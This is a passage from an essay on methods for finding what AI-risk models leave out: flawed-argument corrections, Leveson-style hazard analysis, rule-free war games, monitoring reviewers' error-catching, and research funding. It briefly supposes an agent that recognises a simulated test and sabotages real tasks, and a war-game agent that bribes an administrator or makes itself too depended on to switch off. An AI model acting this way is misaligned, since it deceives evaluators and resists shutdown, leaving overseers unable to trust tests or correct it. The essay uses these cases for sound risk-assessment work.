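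*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in people's real use of language models. It suggests how individual conversations could lead to the larger scenario. Teams of people and AI assistants may outcompete people working alone, even if the assistants have moved the teams' work away from what people value. But the paper describes the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as more permanent, structural and pervasive than anything that happens to one user.

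This work makes parts of the scenario easier to study, but none of it estimates k, the strength of the links between the economy, culture and the state. Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how complex legislation has become, and how AI takes part in lobbying. They admit that researchers lack an outside standard for judging how well a society serves its people.

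Even a good overall measure might not settle the argument with Davidson. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores human influence from 0 (none) to 1 (strong), and counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way to regain influence. This definition is clearer than most, but the score doesn't measure how influence is distributed. A society in which a hundred people decide everything could get the same score as one in which eight billion people each have a little influence.

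## Ways to look for what a model leaves out

Even the newest models of gradual disempowerment leave out something important, and so will their replacements. Researchers can add an allowance for whatever is missing, or look for it.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

Suppose scientists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the chance of catastrophe only if the scientists' argument is sound. The total risk has two parts:

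total risk = (risk if sound × chance of being sound) + (risk if flawed × chance of being flawed)

Suppose the scientists put the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument is flawed, and the risk is one in a thousand if it is. The case where the argument is sound adds about one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the scientists' figure. If the catastrophe happened, it would be about 99.9% certain that the argument had been flawed.

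Past mistakes suggest how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so the share of papers with serious flaws is probably higher. Some flaws are omissions rather than arithmetic errors. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7.

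There is no such record for the risk if the argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues simply suppose in their example that it is one in a thousand. If it were one in a million, the total risk would be two in a billion, and if it were one in ten, the total would be one in ten thousand.

People disagree about this number partly because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. An American particle collider ran for five years with a safety argument that treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety. This was a mistake because nobody would be left to observe the Earth's destruction. The two researchers who found the mistake corrected it and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

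The formula can at least show what someone has to believe to call an experiment safe. Ord and colleagues apply it to the Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and there is a one-in-10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, anyone who calls the collider safe has to defend the claim that the chance of disaster is below 0.15% if the argument is flawed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who put the chance of disaster below 10^-40 in a talk, but no human calculation is reliable enough to support such a figure by itself.

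One objection is that this reasoning would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that holding the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out.

Estimates of AI risk are usually much larger, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes, so correcting for a possibly flawed argument can raise or lower them. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Joseph Carlsmith's 5% estimate rests on a flawed argument. If the risk in that case is 15%, the total is 8%, but if it is 1%, the total is 3.8%. We can't tell from the formula whether clean models overstate the danger.

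What a test leaves out matters more when the results are reassuring. A developer might run an agent a million times in a simulated company network, see no sabotage, and conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about three in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the agent recognises the simulation and would sabotage one real task in a thousand, that possibility alone adds ten in a million to the expected rate.

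People rarely allow for the chance that their own view of the world is wrong unless they are prompted to. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political and economic experts for almost 20 years. Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that the experts almost always worked out their odds as though their view was correct.

### Comparing models that fail differently

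A second argument for a conclusion reduces the chance that the conclusion rests entirely on flawed reasoning. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But if half of each argument's risk comes from an assumption they share, the chance that both are flawed is about one in 2,000.

The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider combines three arguments. Several physical theories imply that small black holes would evaporate. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge. In that case, any danger should already have been seen from black holes made by cosmic rays. If both arguments failed, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

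Tetlock's study of expert forecasts offers some evidence that combining different simplifications improves accuracy. He called experts who apply one big idea to everything "hedgehogs" and those who draw on many ideas "foxes". Individual foxes forecast better than individual hedgehogs, but the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts, because the hedgehogs' extreme errors partly cancelled out.

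Errors cancel only if they point in different directions. Comparing the power-seeking theorem, the race between developers and Carlsmith's chain of probabilities wouldn't reveal gradual disempowerment, because all three leave it out. Ord and colleagues also suggest having one team assess a risk objectively and another try to show that it is real, then having the teams repeatedly criticise each other's work. The second team would be free to look outside the existing models.

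### Starting from the loss

Hazard analysis in the tradition of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, gives such a team somewhere to start. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. They then identify hazards, meaning states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions. Next they draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what information comes back. For every control, they ask what would happen if:

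- nobody used it when it was needed;
- someone used it wrongly;
- it came too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stopped too soon or went on too long.

Finally, they look for circumstances that could bring each of these about.

An outage at Google in 2021 shows the kind of danger Leveson's method can catch. One of the company's programs reduced the computing quota of any service that consistently used less than its share. For one important service, the program received a usage figure that was far too low and calculated a new quota to match. The cut was delayed for several weeks so that someone could object, but nobody received a notice. The program worked as its designers intended, so a search for faulty components could easily have missed the danger. Leveson's method directs attention to feedback, and here the system was in a hazardous state for weeks before anything failed.

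*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the method to AI inside organisations. One case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities using a risk classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Dobbe argues that the system relied on illegitimate inputs, took no account of what an accusation would do to a family, and had no safeguards.

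An analyst at such a benefits office might start with the loss of an innocent family's home. One hazard would be that the office demands repayment before anyone has checked whether the AI is right, and one control would be a caseworker's review. The caseworker might skip the review, approve a false accusation, or finish only after the family has sold the house. The analyst could recommend that the office collect no money while an appeal is open, without knowing why the AI was wrong or whether it has goals of its own. The method therefore suits harms with messy causes better than a method that needs a single triggering event.

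Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared Leveson's method with two older ones, one that lists how each part could fail and one that works backwards from a known failure. Twenty-one students in three groups analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system.

| Method | Share of safety requirements found | Average time |
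|---|---|---|
| Leveson's method | 44% | 116 minutes |
| Listing how each part could fail | 33% | 94 minutes |
| Working backwards from a failure | 23% | 88 minutes |

Leveson's method took longest but found the most requirements per minute. However, each method's share is out of all the requirements that any group found, so the experiment couldn't detect a danger that all three methods missed. Google says it has found hundreds of dangerous scenarios with a few engineer-weeks of work per analysis, though it doesn't say how many would have caused an outage.

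The method also depends on someone drawing the boundary of the system. Dobbe warns that the flexibility of AI makes this hard, and that the people who draw the diagram exercise power over those it affects. This is harder still for gradual disempowerment. A benefits office has managers who can add an appeal, but nobody manages the economy, the state and culture together, and gradual disempowerment may change the goals of anyone who tries.

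### Letting players break the rules

The organisers of a war game usually decide in advance which moves are legal. To find what their rules leave out, they could instead let players attempt anything physically possible. In a game about an AI agent inside a company, one player might bribe the administrator, and another might announce that customers now depend on the agent too much for anyone to switch it off. The umpire would write down every move the rules couldn't handle, and that list would be the main result.

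In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire (2025) argues that official risk assessments should state openly that surprises are possible, and that scenario planning can supply the "structured acts of imagination" this requires.

The evidence on scenario exercises is mixed. Phadnis (2014) reports three field studies in which using several scenarios had no uniform effect on experts' judgements of long-range investments in US transport. Tetlock's results are more worrying. He asked experts whether Canada would break up, when Quebec was considering independence. Their probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 100%, as they should. After he divided the outcomes into detailed scenarios involving election results, referendums and recessions, the total rose to 158% on average and to 209% among the foxes.

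Participants in such exercises usually have to adjust their figures until they add up to 100% again. This didn't repair the foxes' forecasts, which ended up no more accurate than the hedgehogs'. In a summary for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan concludes that merely imagining a possibility made people take it seriously.

A vivid scenario can mislead people as much as a clean model can. A story about insurers, automation taxes and a weakened parliament may seem more likely with every detail, although each added detail can only make it less likely. Training may help. *Using scenarios to forecast outcomes of a refugee crisis* (Wicke, 2019) cites research in which training in scenario generation somewhat improved forecasts. A simple precaution is to record the overall probability before the exercise and change it afterwards only for a reason that someone can state.

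### Checking whether people still catch errors

All these methods require someone to think of the danger. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, propose monitoring whether institutions can still notice and correct their mistakes, an ability that would help against many dangers, including unforeseen ones. They worry that when systems are right often enough to earn trust, people will stop checking them and organisations will lose the ability to check.

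Their proposed indicators include how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they overrule the AI, how quickly an organisation finds and repairs a mistake, and how many planted errors reviewers catch. The planted errors are especially useful because a high approval rate could mean either that the AI is very good or that the reviewer has stopped reading.

Suppose an AI system makes 100 serious errors in its first year and reviewers catch 90% of them, so ten get through. A better version makes 40 errors in the second year, but the reviewers have come to trust it and catch 60%, so 16 get through. A test of the AI alone would show a large improvement but miss the decline in review, which could be measured by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

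Kasneci and Kasneci call their indicators illustrative and say nobody has validated them for general use. Monitoring may also take up reviewers' time and reduce privacy. People can plant only errors they already know how to recognise. An office could catch every false invoice and still lose any real say over what it buys and why. The proposal also works best inside one organisation, and Kasneci and Kasneci say the field still lacks measures of wider institutional error correction.

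### Paying for searches that may fail

A funder who compares every proposal by its likely results over two years will rarely choose this work. Funders could instead reserve some money for dangerous subjects that lack good research methods. Suppose a funder makes 20 grants and reserves four for attempts to measure human influence. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, there is a 34% chance that at least one works. The funder gives up only the four weakest proposals it would otherwise have funded.

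The argument for portfolios is mostly theoretical. In the game about gems and mountains, players were less drawn to the known prize when they had rivals, but a funder can simply pay some people to explore.

Reserved grants will achieve little if the funder cancels them at the first lack of visible results. Paying for a clear account of a failed attempt would let someone like Wentworth's Alice show what she had learned. If five teams would each spend six months reaching the same dead end, a report from the first could save the other four a combined two years of work. To discourage people from taking the money without making a serious attempt, the funder could ask them to state at the start what they will try and what would count as success.

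Safety reporting in other industries gives some guidance. Dobbe notes that people avoid reporting systems when the form is unclear, when nobody follows up, or when they fear someone will use the information against them. Even in aviation, which is known for its safety culture, Boeing bypassed checks on how new engines would affect the 737 MAX's automated controls, and two of the planes crashed.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus supports more work on systemic risk and calls research on AI's effects on society "greatly under-emphasized". It attributes this to the subject being prospective and systemic, which is close to premise 1, that researchers choose what to analyse partly by how easy it is to analyse. It recommends field tests, analysis of how people use AI, shared incident reports, and structured methods from fields such as nuclear safety. It also calls for research on gradual disempowerment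 and on institutions that could prevent it. It gives the example of a study of Reddit posts, in which discussion of emotional dependence on chatbots rose sharply nearly six months before the mainstream press reported the problem.

But the document excludes policy research, and its contributors don't all agree on how to rank its recommendations. A funder who gave them all equal weight could spread the money too thinly. Suppose a team of ten researchers has listed 50 hazards, and each hazard needs a full year of one person's time before the work is useful. Dividing the team's year equally would give each hazard about ten weeks, which isn't enough for any of them. The team could instead spend a full year on each of ten hazards, but to choose those well it needs some idea of which are the most dangerous.

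If the team spent a week on each of the five hazards, it would have most of the year left for those that look worst. Any published estimate of the total risk should still include the others, with a wide range for each, because a week's work will rarely justify counting a hazard as zero.
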